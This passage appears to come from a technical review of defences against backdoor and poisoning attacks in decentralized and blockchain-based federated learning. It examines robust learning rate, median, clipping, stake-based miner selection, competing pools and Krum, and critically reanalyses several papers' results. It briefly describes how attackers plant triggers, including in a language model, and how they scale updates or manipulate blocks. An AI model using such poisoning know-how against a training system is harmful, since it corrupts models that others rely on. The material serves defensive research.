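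*Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (July 2026) describes a method in which nodes vote together on an update's origin but judge its behaviour individually. Nodes first reject updates of unusual size or direction. The network then votes on whether each remaining update has a valid record of who created it and how it spread. Finally, each node privately audits the approved updates it has received and decides which ones to average.

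In the audit, a node runs each model it receives on its own clean, private examples. The model's score is the largest change in output compared with the node's own previous model, not its accuracy. The node removes any model whose score exceeds the median by more than three times the median distance of the scores from it. For example, if five models score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.60, the median is 0.12 and the median distance from it is 0.01. The limit is therefore 0.15, and the node removes the model that scored 0.60.

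This can reveal changes that an accuracy test would miss. For instance, backdoor training may lower a model's confidence that a clean image shows a seven, even if seven remains its top prediction. But if the backdoor barely affects clean outputs, the model might score 0.14 in this example and pass.

The experiments included backdoors. On MNIST, the trigger was a white three-by-three-pixel square meant to make the model answer "zero". In a language task, it was a rare pair of words meant to make the model produce a chosen next word. With 15 nodes, the whole system caught 96.1% of invalid updates on MNIST and 95.7% in the language task, and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.4% of honest updates. These detection rates combine backdoors with oversized updates, updates in the wrong direction and old updates resent by lazy nodes, so they do not show how many backdoors the system caught.

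The audit also relies on the node's previous model being sound. If that model already contains a backdoor, an update with the same backdoor may change its outputs very little, while an honest update that weakens the backdoor may change them more.

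## Aggregation rules that suppress backdoors

Voting protects the model only if validators can recognise malicious updates. Another kind of defence changes the aggregation rule to limit how much a few malicious clients can influence each parameter, even if nobody identifies them. DBFL takes this approach, and the main part of its rule is the robust learning rate (RLR). Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, developed RLR for federated learning with an ordinary server.

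### How the robust learning rate works

Ozdayi and colleagues assume that an attacker has to push at least some parameters in directions that honest training does not. Their robust learning rate (RLR) defense counts how many clients push each parameter up and how many push it down. If neither side has a clear majority, the server reverses the averaged update for that parameter.

Each client's change to parameter $i$, written $\Delta_i^k$, counts as +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if there is no change. The learning rate for that parameter is

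$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i^k)\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's usual learning rate and $\theta$ is a threshold the operator chooses. The server multiplies the average change by $\eta_i$ and adds the result to the old parameter.

With ten clients and a threshold of 4, at least seven clients must agree for the step to go ahead. A seven-to-three split gives 7 − 3 = 4, which meets the threshold, but a six-to-four split gives only 2, so the server reverses the step.

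A normal step lowers the clients' training loss. Reversing it raises the loss, including the attacker's loss on the backdoor task, so RLR moves the model away from the backdoor rather than only slowing how fast the model learns it.

The threshold has to be higher than the number of malicious clients. If the honest votes on a parameter cancel out, four attackers voting together produce a sum of 4 and get their step accepted. But a higher threshold reverses more of the steps that honest clients need. Ozdayi and colleagues chose 4 for IID data by trying different values.

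Honest clients often disagree even without an attack. If ten clients' votes on a parameter were coin flips, RLR with a threshold of 4 would reverse the step about 66% of the time. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) reports that RLR reversed a significant number of parameters in an experiment with IID clothing images and no malicious clients.

Ozdayi and colleagues prove that training with RLR converges if, among other conditions, the chance of reversing any given parameter is below 25%. With ten clients voting independently and a threshold of 4, each client would have to vote for the same direction about three times out of four to meet that condition. The DBFL paper reproduces the theorem in an appendix but does not check whether its experiments meet its conditions.

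### The median, clipping and noise

With an even number of clients, the coordinate-wise median is the average of the two middle values. A single extreme value cannot move it far.

The earlier example with ten clients shows how the median and RLR differ. Suppose the parameter is at 0.50, and the nine honest clients change it by −0.04, −0.03 and so on up to +0.04. The attacker sends either 0.80 or, after scaling its change by ten, 3.50. In both cases, five clients push the parameter up, four push it down and one leaves it alone, so the votes add up to 1 and RLR reverses the step.

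| Aggregation rule | Result if the attacker sends 0.80 | Result if the attacker sends 3.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Average with RLR | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Median with RLR | 0.495 | 0.495 |

The median limits the attacker to a small step of 0.005, but an attacker who takes part in hundreds of rounds can accumulate many such steps. RLR reverses the step. If the attacker scales its update, however, averaging with RLR lowers the parameter to 0.20, which could damage the model.

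RLR can also miss a scaled update. Suppose all nine honest clients lower the parameter from 0.50 to 0.48 while the attacker sends 3.50. The vote on direction is nine to one, so RLR keeps the averaged step. But the attacker's large value raises the average to 0.782, the same result as without a defence. The median would be 0.48.

Clipping fixes this by limiting the size of each update before averaging. If $\lVert\Delta^k\rVert$ is the overall length of a client's update and $M$ is the limit, the server uses

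$$\frac{\Delta^k}{\max(1, \lVert\Delta^k\rVert / M)}$$

Clipping shrinks an update ten times longer than the limit to a tenth of its size and leaves updates within the limit unchanged. Ozdayi and colleagues point out that robust learning rate (RLR) works together with clipping.

Operators often combine clipping with Gaussian noise, adding a small random number to every parameter to try to blur the precise changes that make up a backdoor. In the tests by Ozdayi and colleagues, the server adds the noise after averaging. In DBFL, each participant adds it to its own update before sending, mainly for privacy. A malicious participant can leave the noise out without anyone else being able to tell, in which case only the honest participants' noise masks its update in the average.

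### Results without a blockchain

Ozdayi and colleagues first tested RLR on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with IID data and a tenth of the clients malicious. The attackers added a small plus sign to half of their sandal images and labelled those images as sneakers.

| Aggregation rule | Backdoor accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 1% | 93.5% |
| Average | 100% | 93.4% |
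| Average with clipping and noise | 100% | 93.2% |
| Median | 100% | 92.8% |
| Average with RLR | 0% | 92.9% |
| Average with RLR, clipping and noise | 0.5% | 92.2% |

RLR removed the backdoor and lowered validation accuracy by half a percentage point. Ozdayi and colleagues also tested averaging with RLR on these images with other triggers, clipping limits and noise levels, and only one result looks like a failure. Backdoor accuracy was 98.7% with a copyright sign as the trigger and neither clipping nor noise. Adding a tiny amount of noise brought it to zero, so the high figure may come from a failed run or a misprint.

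Clipping and noise suppressed backdoors better when the noise was stronger, but the outcome depended on the trigger. With the most noise and the loosest clipping limit, backdoor accuracy was still 92.3% for the plus-sign trigger but fell to 25.4% for a square trigger. Validation accuracy fell to about 85% in both cases.

RLR reduced validation accuracy more as the number of attackers grew. With eight of 40 clients malicious, accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 92.9% for plain averaging under the same attack. With 16 malicious, it was 82.5%, compared with 92.7%. Backdoor accuracy stayed at zero, but the threshold had to rise from 12 to 20, so at least 30 of the 40 clients had to agree on the direction of a step.

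On CIFAR-10, also with IID data, the attackers tried to make the model classify dogs marked with a plus sign as horses. RLR reduced backdoor accuracy from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% of an unattacked model.

### DBFL's backdoor test

*A Blockchain-Based Federated-Learning Framework for Defense against Backdoor Attacks* tests a similar attack on the MNIST digits. Ten participants held equal, randomly chosen shares of the data, and all trained in each of 100 rounds. The one malicious participant placed a small "@" in the bottom right corner of half of its fives and labelled them as sevens. The RLR threshold was 4, and the neural network had the same design as the one Ozdayi and colleagues used.

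Li, Qin and Luo compared plain federated learning, federated learning with noise, and three versions of DBFL. In these versions, 80%, 50% and 20% of participants, respectively, combined RLR with averaging, and the rest combined it with the median.

| System | Backdoor accuracy | Validation accuracy | Accuracy on clean fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated learning | 99.8% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| With noise only | 98.5% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
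| DBFL, 20% using the median | 9.6% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| DBFL, 50% using the median | 9.3% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| DBFL, 80% using the median | 9.1% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

DBFL lowered backdoor accuracy by about 90 percentage points and validation accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Noise alone lowered backdoor accuracy by only 1.3 points, although Li, Qin and Luo present it as one of the measures that limit backdoors.

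They also write that the global model's accuracy increases as more participants use the median, but in their table validation accuracy falls from 95.6% to 94.8%. Backdoor accuracy improves slightly, falling from 9.6% to 9.1%, but MNIST's test set has 892 fives, so the difference is only four or five images. Without repeated runs, it could easily be due to chance.

Ozdayi and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that DBFL's combination of RLR and the median is an improvement. When they searched for the settings that minimized the median's backdoor accuracy on IID data, the best setting for each of the four triggers they tried used clipping and strong noise without RLR.

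### What caused the drop

The table cannot separate the effect of the blockchain from the effect of RLR because all three DBFL rows use both and the other two rows use neither. To measure the blockchain's contribution, Li, Qin and Luo would have needed to test RLR on an ordinary server and the blockchain with plain averaging.

Other evidence suggests that RLR, rather than the blockchain, suppresses the backdoor in DBFL. Ozdayi and colleagues used the same threshold as DBFL and a similar attack on similar images, and reduced backdoor accuracy from 100% to zero without a blockchain. A test in *Defending the Edge* (2025) matched DBFL's setup even more closely, with IID data and ten clients that all took part in every round. RLR on an ordinary server held backdoor accuracy to 2.35%.

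DBFL's simulation also gave the ledger little opportunity to suppress the backdoor. Every node stayed online and every miner waited for all the updates, so all the candidate blocks contained the same updates, including the backdoored one. Choosing a different miner's block would not have changed the model. DBFL's stakes affect which block is chosen but do not reduce any update's weight in the aggregation.

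The rows also differ in a column labelled M, which is 2 for the DBFL systems and 0 for the others. The meaning of M is unclear, because Li, Qin and Luo define it as the miners, but Ozdayi and colleagues use it for the clipping limit in a very similar table. If DBFL's updates were also clipped, clipping is another difference between the systems being compared.

DBFL's remaining backdoor accuracy of about 9% is higher than the zero that Ozdayi and colleagues achieved. Li, Qin and Luo do not report how often an unattacked model would mistake a marked five for a seven, so some of the 9% could be ordinary error. The noise may also have weakened RLR. DBFL's participants add it before the votes are counted, so it can flip the signs of small changes. In the earlier experiments, the server added it afterwards.

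The DBFL paper mistakenly expands RLR as "reverse layer-wise relevance". The procedure it describes is the robust learning rate, which works on individual parameters and does not involve layers or relevance.

### One block, several models

Li, Qin and Luo let participants choose between averaging and the median to suit their own circumstances, but participants who choose differently can get different models from the same block. In the earlier example of ten updates, when the attacker sends 0.80, a participant that averages gets 0.47 and one that uses the median gets 0.495, even though both apply RLR.

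This can interfere with the next round's vote. Suppose both participants train on similar data and arrive at a parameter value of 0.48. The first has raised the parameter by 0.01 and the second has lowered it by 0.015, so they vote in opposite directions although they agree on its value. RLR may then reverse a step that honest participants support.

The differences can also build up. Li, Qin and Luo describe the updates in a block as gradients, which are changes to the parameters rather than complete parameters. If each participant adds the combined change to its own model, nothing in the next block makes the models match again.

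Mixed rules also make the published results harder to interpret. DBFL's table gives one backdoor accuracy per system, but participants within a system did not all have the same model. Li, Qin and Luo do not explain whose model they measured or whether they took an average. If eight participants had a backdoor accuracy of zero and two had 45%, the average would be 9%, which would hide a serious problem for those two.

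*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) avoids this by reporting the highest backdoor accuracy and the lowest clean accuracy among the honest nodes in its benchmark of systems where each node computes its own model. For DBFL, the simplest solution would be to make everyone use the same rule.

### Non-IID data

RLR treats disagreement between clients as a sign of an attack, but honest clients also disagree when their data differ. Ozdayi and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits from 3,383 people, drawing about 34 clients in each round and raising the threshold to 7. When the backdoor trigger was a plus sign, copyright sign or Apple logo, RLR reduced backdoor accuracy from more than 99% to zero. Validation accuracy fell from 98.5% to about 95%, a much larger loss than on IID clothing images.

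Because RLR slows training, it was also tested with activation delayed until the model had nearly converged. On IID data, this removed an established backdoor within 83 rounds, with validation accuracy at 93.1%. On non-IID data with a threshold of 7, backdoor accuracy fell from 99% to 2%, then rose to 45%. With a threshold of 8, it was 1.4% at the end of training. A small error in the threshold can therefore let a backdoor return long after it seems to have been removed.

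*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on non-IID data, using server-based federated learning. A tenth of the clients were malicious, and the attack lasted 300 rounds. The test included a fixed trigger and two attacks, A3FL and IBA, that optimise the trigger so that the model responds to it more strongly. The table shows average backdoor accuracy over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

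| Dataset and attack | Average | Median | RLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | 58.2% | 59.5% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-10, A3FL | 96.9% | 98.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, IBA | 100% | 100% | 60.8% |
| FEMNIST, fixed trigger | 65.2% | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| FEMNIST, A3FL | 60.1% | 53.7% | 0.2% |
| FEMNIST, IBA | 97.6% | 99.8% | 73.9% |

RLR did better than averaging and the median in every row, but the average figures don't show how unstable it was on CIFAR-10. Backdoor accuracy under RLR reached 100% at some point in all three attacks on that dataset. With the fixed trigger, it also stayed above 50% for 97 rounds after the attack ended.

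No aggregation rule can filter out a weakness that the model learned from clean data. Dao and colleagues found that IBA's optimised triggers could fool the model on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates, because the triggers exploit features learned from clean data. RLR's 60.8% against IBA is close to this starting level, so RLR may have suppressed much of what the malicious updates added.

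The median and RLR greatly reduced ordinary accuracy when Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without attackers. Plain averaging reached 74.8%, the median 54.1% and RLR 27.9%. The median probably loses accuracy because it ignores information that only a minority of clients have. If three of ten clients have pictures of a rare class and raise a parameter to recognise it, but the other seven leave that parameter unchanged, the median leaves it unchanged too.

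The median is also less protective with very few clients. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a test with four clients in which the median lowered backdoor accuracy from 94.9% to 49.8%.

### Harder images and changing numbers of clients

Results on IID data conflict on how well RLR works on more complex images. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* used the same threshold as DBFL, with one malicious client among the ten in each round. Against an ordinary square trigger, RLR kept average backdoor accuracy to 5% on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it was 66% with one network and 77% with another, about the same as with plain averaging. An attack designed to exploit RLR's reversals averaged 41% backdoor accuracy even on Fashion-MNIST.

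*Defending the Edge* reports a much better result on IID CIFAR-10, with backdoor accuracy between 2% and 5% for six attacks. But average accuracy on clean images was 76.7%, about 11 points lower than without a defence, and the loss on CIFAR-100 was about 18 points. A stricter threshold would explain both the stronger protection and the larger loss of accuracy. In *FedBAP* (2025), backdoor accuracy under RLR ranged from 13% to 100% across attacks and IID datasets.

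DBFL's MNIST result is therefore weak evidence that it would protect a model trained on more complex images. Bouchiha and colleagues also found backdoors easier to contain on MNIST. They tested 13 defences, not including RLR, and all except clipping with noise contained the A3FL attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the IBA attack reached at least 67% backdoor accuracy against every defence.

A fixed threshold also causes problems when the number of attackers changes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnCAgg* that malicious clients may behave honestly in some rounds and attack together in others, so a fixed threshold is sometimes too strict and sometimes too loose. Their experiments cover untargeted poisoning, but the argument also applies to RLR, whose threshold must exceed the number of attackers in each round.

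The number of honest participants matters too, especially in DBFL, which allows nodes to disconnect. With a threshold of 4 and only six updates in a block, five must agree. With three updates, the votes can add up to at most 3, so RLR would reverse every step, even if all three participants were honest and agreed completely. The model would get worse with each such round. DBFL's experiments could not reveal this because all ten participants were always online. Setting the threshold as a share of the updates in the block would avoid the problem.

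A shared ledger may still help an aggregation rule by giving every node all the updates. Bouchiha and colleagues studied systems without a ledger or a server, in which nodes exchange models only with their neighbours. Several defences that kept backdoor accuracy at about 16–21% with a central server did worse there, and one let it rise to nearly 100%. The researchers attribute this partly to nodes receiving too few updates to recognise an unusual one. A DBFL participant reads all the updates from the block, so its aggregation rule has as much information as a server's would.

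## Choosing whose block counts: work, stake and competing pools

An aggregation rule can combine only the updates it receives. In VBFL and DBFL these are the updates in one block, which a single miner assembles. A dishonest miner whose block wins can therefore influence the global model without sending a malicious update of its own.

### What a dishonest winner can do

Suppose one of VBFL's five validators approves a poisoned update and the other four reject it. The miner cannot change these votes without forging signatures, but it can leave three of the rejections out of its block. That leaves one vote for and one against, and VBFL accepts ties, so every device includes the poisoned update in its model. The other miners received all the votes and could notice the omission, but under VBFL's rule they accept the block of the miner with the most stake, even if votes are missing.

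DBFL's miners have no votes to withhold, but they can leave updates out of a block. With DBFL's threshold, RLR reverses every step when a block contains only three updates. A winning miner could therefore damage the model by recording three honest updates and omitting the other seven.

### How devices earn stake in VBFL

A device's stake in VBFL is the sum of its past rewards, which depend on its role in each round. The table gives Chen and colleagues' reward rules and the amounts those rules imply for the main experiment, in which each device trained five times per round on its 3,000 images.

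| Role | Reward | Amount per round |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Training passes × number of examples, unless most votes are against the update | 5 × 3,000 = 15,000 |
| Validator | 1 for each worker's signature checked and 1 for each vote | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| Miner | 1 for each validator's signature checked | 5 × 12 = 60 |

Almost all stake therefore comes from accepted training. A validator would need 625 rounds to earn what a worker earns from one accepted update. Chen and colleagues intended this gap because they regard checking as a duty and want stake to measure a device's contribution to learning. But a validator earns its 24 units whether or not its votes are honest, so a high stake is not evidence that a device has judged others fairly.

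Chen and colleagues describe no check on the number of examples a worker claims. If an attacker claimed 30,000 examples instead of 3,000 and its updates passed the vote, it would earn stake ten times as fast as an honest device.

Roles are assigned at random, so with three miners among 20 devices, even the device with the most stake is a miner in only 15% of rounds and cannot win more often than that. This also limits the damage if an attacker later takes over a device that earned its stake honestly.

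### VBFL's stake rule against proof of work

To test the stake rule, Chen and colleagues built a version of VBFL that chooses the winning miner by proof of work. They again used 20 devices, three of them malicious, and 100 rounds per run.

| Rule for choosing the winner | Runs | Rounds won by a malicious device |
|---|---|---|
| Most stake | 3 | 0, 0 and 0 |
| Proof of work, difficulty 1 | 1 | 6 |
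| Proof of work, difficulty 2 | 1 | 10 |

If all devices are equally fast, the three malicious ones should win about 15 of 100 proof-of-work rounds. They won fewer, possibly because other devices blacklisted them after repeated rejections. The difference between six and ten wins could easily be chance, since each difficulty level had only one run.

The stake rule should produce this result if the malicious devices are the three with the least stake, because one of them can then win only when all three are miners in the same round, which happens about once in 1,140 rounds. The stake curves show that they did have little stake, which grew very slowly and stopped growing early in all five runs, including the two with proof of work. VBFL's vote caused this by rejecting their noisy updates, which denied them the worker's reward. The stake rule therefore depends on the vote, and can keep malicious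 devices from winning only as reliably as the vote rejects their updates.

The experiment also counted the rounds that malicious devices won, but these devices assembled their blocks honestly when they served as miners, so even their 16 wins under proof of work did no damage. The comparison is good evidence that stake keeps devices with a record of rejected updates from winning, but it does not show how much this improves the model.

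### DBFL's score: accuracy and past stake

*A Blockchain-Based Federated-Learning Framework for Defense against Backdoor Attacks* adds the accuracy of the miner's own model to the choice. Each miner $j$ receives the score

$$Q_j = \omega\,\alpha_j + (1-\omega)\,\beta_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the accuracy of miner $j$'s model divided by the total accuracy of all miners' models, and $\beta_j$ is miner $j$'s share of all miners' past stake. The weight $\omega$ ranges from 0, where only stake counts, to 1, where only accuracy counts.

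Suppose there are two miners and $\omega$ is 0.5. The honest miner has a model that is 96% accurate and a stake of 400, while the attacker has a stake of 600. The table compares an attacker whose model is full of noise with one whose model contains a backdoor.

| Attacker's model | Clean accuracy | Honest miner's score | Attacker's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 10% | 0.5 × 0.906 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.653 | 0.5 × 0.094 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.347 | Honest miner |
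| Backdoored | 95% | 0.5 × 0.503 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.451 | 0.5 × 0.497 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.549 | Attacker |

The accuracy term easily stops the noisy miner but barely separates the backdoored miner from the honest one. In this example, the backdoored miner would need only about 1% more stake than the honest miner to make up for being one percentage point less accurate.

Li, Qin and Luo measure accuracy on a shared set of MNIST digits, so all miners get the same result for the same model. This avoids the disputes that private test data can cause in VBFL. But accuracy on clean digits does not reveal a backdoor. In the paper's backdoor test, the undefended model had learned the backdoor but was more accurate on clean digits than any of the three versions of DBFL, so a contest on clean accuracy would have selected it.

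The score also measures the miner's model, not the block it assembled, so a miner could train an excellent model, win the round and still omit other participants' updates.

### DBFL's stake curves

Li, Qin and Luo tracked the stakes of ten participants, one of which carried out a backdoor attack. When only past stake determined the winner, the attacker's stake was unaffected. When $\omega$ was 0.5 or 1, the attacker ended with the lowest stake. They conclude that the accuracy term makes malicious participants less likely to win.

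This is weak evidence. Any one of the ten participants would have a 10% chance of finishing last even if the rule had no effect. The paper does not report repeated runs or give a figure for the size of the gap.

The reward rules suggest that the gap should be small. Every DBFL participant earns a basic reward equal to the number of training passes times the number of examples, regardless of votes or accuracy tests. With 6,000 images and five passes, an attacker earns 30,000 units a round, the same as an honest participant. Accuracy can affect stake only through the extra reward for mining. For a miner that handles ten updates, the printed formulas give 10 units for checking signatures and 10 for mining. The basic reward would then be over 99% of the total, but the paper reports 75%, so the experiments may have used a different scale.

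### How an attacker builds up stake

DBFL and VBFL both treat stake as a sign of good behaviour, but an attacker can earn it too, for example by sending backdoored updates from the start. In DBFL these updates earn the full basic reward, and in VBFL they earn the worker's reward whenever they pass the accuracy vote, which a backdoored update can do.

A patient attacker can instead train honestly at first. In VBFL's experiment, a device was a worker in 60% of rounds on average, so after 50 rounds it would have about 450,000 units of stake if its updates passed every vote. If it then misbehaves, VBFL withholds rewards for rejected updates but does not take back the stake it has already earned. A device that joined in round 50 would need about 50 rounds of honest work to catch up. Designs that confiscate deposits can take stake away, but only after someone identifies the misconduct.

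The stake rule therefore works best against attackers that are conspicuous from the beginning, like the noisy devices in VBFL's test.

### Proof of federated learning: competing pools

Another approach is to let groups of clients build rival models and keep the best one. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Proof of Federated Learning*, proposed this to save the energy that proof of work spends on puzzles with no other use. Miners compete by training models instead:

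1. Someone who needs a model, the requester, publishes a task with a reward. A platform selects the task with the highest reward.
2. Miners work in groups called pools. The members of a pool train on their own data, and its manager combines their updates. They repeat this until they have to submit a model.
3. Each manager measures the model's accuracy on the requester's test data and publishes a block that contains the result and the information needed to verify it.
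4. Other nodes verify the results. The pool with the most accurate model adds its block to the chain, delivers the model and receives the reward.

The test data may be sensitive, and a rival could copy a model that a pool published too early. Qu and colleagues therefore use cryptographic methods that calculate a model's accuracy without revealing the model or the data. A later version, *A Platform-Free Proof of Federated Learning Consensus Mechanism for Sustainable Blockchains* (2022), replaces the platform with smart contracts that rank the models and pay the winners.

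Separate pools could limit poisoning, although Qu and colleagues did not design the method for that purpose. A malicious client can affect only its own pool's model, and if that model loses, the attack does not affect the global model.

If the attacker's pool wins, however, the attack has more effect than it would have without pools. In the earlier example with ten clients, an attacker that sent 0.80 moved the average from 0.50 to 0.53. If the clients form two pools of five, the attacker's pool averages (4 × 0.50 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.56 and the other averages 0.50. The average from the pool that scores better on the test data becomes the global model.

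### Krum: keeping the update closest to its neighbours

Pool competition fails if every pool contains an attacker, so each pool may also need a filter of its own. One option is Krum, which BlockDFL's verifiers use to compare candidate models. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed it for training with an ordinary server. Krum gives each update $V_i$ a score:

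$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to $V_i$, $n$ is the number of clients, and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the operator wants to withstand. Krum selects the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Suppose four honest clients send 0.47, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.53 for a parameter, and an attacker sends 0.80. With $f = 1$, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the two nearest other updates. The update of 0.51 has the lowest score, 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005. The attacker's score is 0.27² + 0.29² = 0.157, so Krum rejects its update by a wide margin.

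Krum can still select an attacker's update if it is close to the honest ones. If the attacker sends 0.525, its score is 0.00025, which is lower than the 0.000325 for 0.51. Krum then selects the attacker's update without averaging it with any honest ones. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports an attack with ten clients in which Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds.

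Blanchard and colleagues prove that training with Krum converges under several conditions. One is that the number of clients, $n$, must exceed $2f + 2$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients, so at most three of ten clients can be malicious. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a robustness bound for a slightly adapted version of Krum whenever fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

The original proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, which is untrue when clients have non-IID data. The honest updates must vary little relative to the size of the true gradient. With ten clients and one attacker, the true gradient must be at least about 4.8 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest update. This condition is harder to meet late in training, when gradients are small.

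### Krum Federated Chain

García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, tested competing pools as a defence, first with plain averaging inside each pool and then with Krum. They used three image datasets:

- EMNIST digits, with 200 clients in three pools
- Fashion-MNIST, also with 200 clients in three pools
- CIFAR-10, with 100 clients in two pools

Some attackers gave their training images random wrong labels. Others planted a backdoor triggered by a small square, cross or single pixel, and scaled up their updates to replace the model. The table shows the range of backdoor accuracy over the three datasets after the last round. With ten classes, a backdoor accuracy of about 10% means the attack failed.

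| System | One malicious client | One malicious client per pool |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging on a server | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Blockchain with proof of work or stake | 97–100% | 99–100% |
| Competing pools with averaging | 8–12% | 82–100% |
| Krum on a server | 9–10% | 7–10% |
| Competing pools with Krum (KFC) | 8–10% | 8–10% |

In the systems without pools, the last column refers to the same number of attackers as there were pools in the others.

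Choosing the winner by work or stake gave no protection, because whichever miner won averaged all the updates, including the malicious one. Competing pools with averaging protected the model only when at least one pool was free of attackers. Label flipping produced the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, competing pools with averaging reached 96.2% accuracy when one pool was under attack and about 56% when both were. With Krum, accuracy was about 89% in both cases.

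Krum on an ordinary server suppressed the backdoor about as well as KFC did, so the protection against attacks on every pool most likely comes from Krum, not from the ledger or the competition. The competition may have slightly improved ordinary accuracy. With one malicious client, KFC was 88.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 86.4% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 88.2% and 85.4% for Krum alone.

### Why the backdoored pool lost

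García-Márquez and colleagues argue that learning a backdoor interferes with learning the main task, so a backdoored pool will usually be less accurate and lose. Their own results show that this is not always true. They also tested the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 10% of values for each parameter before averaging. With one attacker, this produced a model with 99.9% backdoor accuracy on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Its clean accuracy equalled that of the competing pools on EMNIST (99.3%) and exceeded it on Fashion-MNIST (90.6% against 89.6%), so comparing accuracy would have given no grounds for rejecting it.

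The attackers' scaling probably made their pools easier to beat. On Fashion-MNIST, a server using plain averaging had 84.6% clean accuracy under the scaled attack, about five points below the competing pools. An attacker that planted its backdoor slowly, without scaling, might reduce clean accuracy less and so win more often. García-Márquez and colleagues used a simple, fixed trigger and acknowledge that KFC needs testing against more sophisticated backdoors.

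The chance that at least one pool has no attackers also falls quickly as the number of attackers grows. If 200 clients, five of them malicious, are split at random among three pools, at least one pool has no malicious clients about 37% of the time. With ten malicious clients, or 5% of the total, the chance is about 5%.

García-Márquez and colleagues describe KFC as a defence against any configuration of these attacks. But in the test where all pools were under attack, each contained one malicious client and Krum's $f$ was set to 1, so Krum had the correct number of attackers. The test did not cover a case where ten attackers gather in one pool and two in another while the operator still expects one in each.

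### Resilient Federated Chain

*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, February 2026), from the same group, generalises the design. It lets the operator choose both the aggregation rule inside the pools and the measure that decides the winner, such as accuracy or loss. Unlike accuracy, loss takes into account how much probability a model gives to the right answer.

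They added a fourth dataset, CelebA-S, on which the model decides whether a celebrity is smiling. Each client holds pictures of only one person, so the data are non-IID. Training ran for 100 rounds, with 75 clients in each.

The label-flipping results agree with those for KFC. When one pool was under attack and loss decided the winner, competing pools with averaging reached 92% accuracy on CelebA-S and 96% on CIFAR-10. When all pools were under attack, pools with averaging fell to 51% and 16%, while pools with Krum reached 89% and 84%. Without any attack, however, Krum was 84% accurate on CIFAR-10 with or without pools, compared with 97% for averaging on a server. Krum was less accurate partly because it uses only one client's update.

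The backdoor results are harder to interpret. The table shows backdoor accuracy after the last round, with attackers in every pool and the winner chosen by loss.

| System | CelebA-S | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging on a server | 80% | 93% | 91% | 98% |
| Competing pools with averaging | 79% | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| Krum on a server | 69% | 58% | 69% | 76% |
| Competing pools with Krum | 78% | 58% | 72% | 78% |

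García-Márquez and colleagues cite high loss on the backdoor test as evidence that the defence succeeded, although backdoor accuracy of 58–78% would normally mean that it had failed. On EMNIST, the loss was 12.06 with Krum in the pools and 0.09 with averaging. They interpret the high loss as the model giving the attacker's label with low confidence, and suggest that a real system could ignore such uncertain answers.

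The numbers do not support this interpretation if the loss is the usual cross-entropy. A model that ranks a label first among ten must give it a probability of at least 10%, so the loss on that image is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. The 78% of images on which the attack succeeded therefore contribute at most 1.8 to the average loss of 12.06, and the rest comes from the 22% on which it failed. The high loss shows that the model gave the attacker's label almost no probability on those 22%, but it does not show that the model was uncertain about the others.

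The figures might make more sense if only about a fifth of the test images contained the trigger, because a clean model would then get most of the test right by recognising ordinary images. The paper does not describe its test this way, and it does not report backdoor accuracy for an unattacked model, which would help settle the question. Without that figure, the results are weak evidence that the design stops backdoors. They also provide no evidence that pools stop backdoors better than Krum alone, since backdoor accuracy was the same or slightly higher with pools on every dataset.

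As in the 2025 experiments, every pool contained attackers, but they could not overwhelm all the pools. García-Márquez and colleagues ensured that at least one pool met the conditions of its aggregation rule, including Krum's limit on the number of attackers. The design therefore still needs one sufficiently honest pool, although that pool no longer has to be free of attackers.

### Who compares the pools, and on whose data

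All these contests need test data that the competitors accept. Qu and colleagues use the requester's private data, so the requester has to supply a fair test. In KFC, every miner uses the same set of images, taken from the dataset's standard test images. Resilient Federated Chain uses a public validation set, which lets miners check each other's results, but a dishonest pool could train on that set to raise its score and add a backdoor to the same model.

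Because clients' data are private, a suitable public test set may be hard to find. If clients' data differ, the contest also favours pools whose data resemble the test set. A pool of hospitals that treat rare conditions might lose every round even if all its members are honest, and its updates would then never enter the global model.

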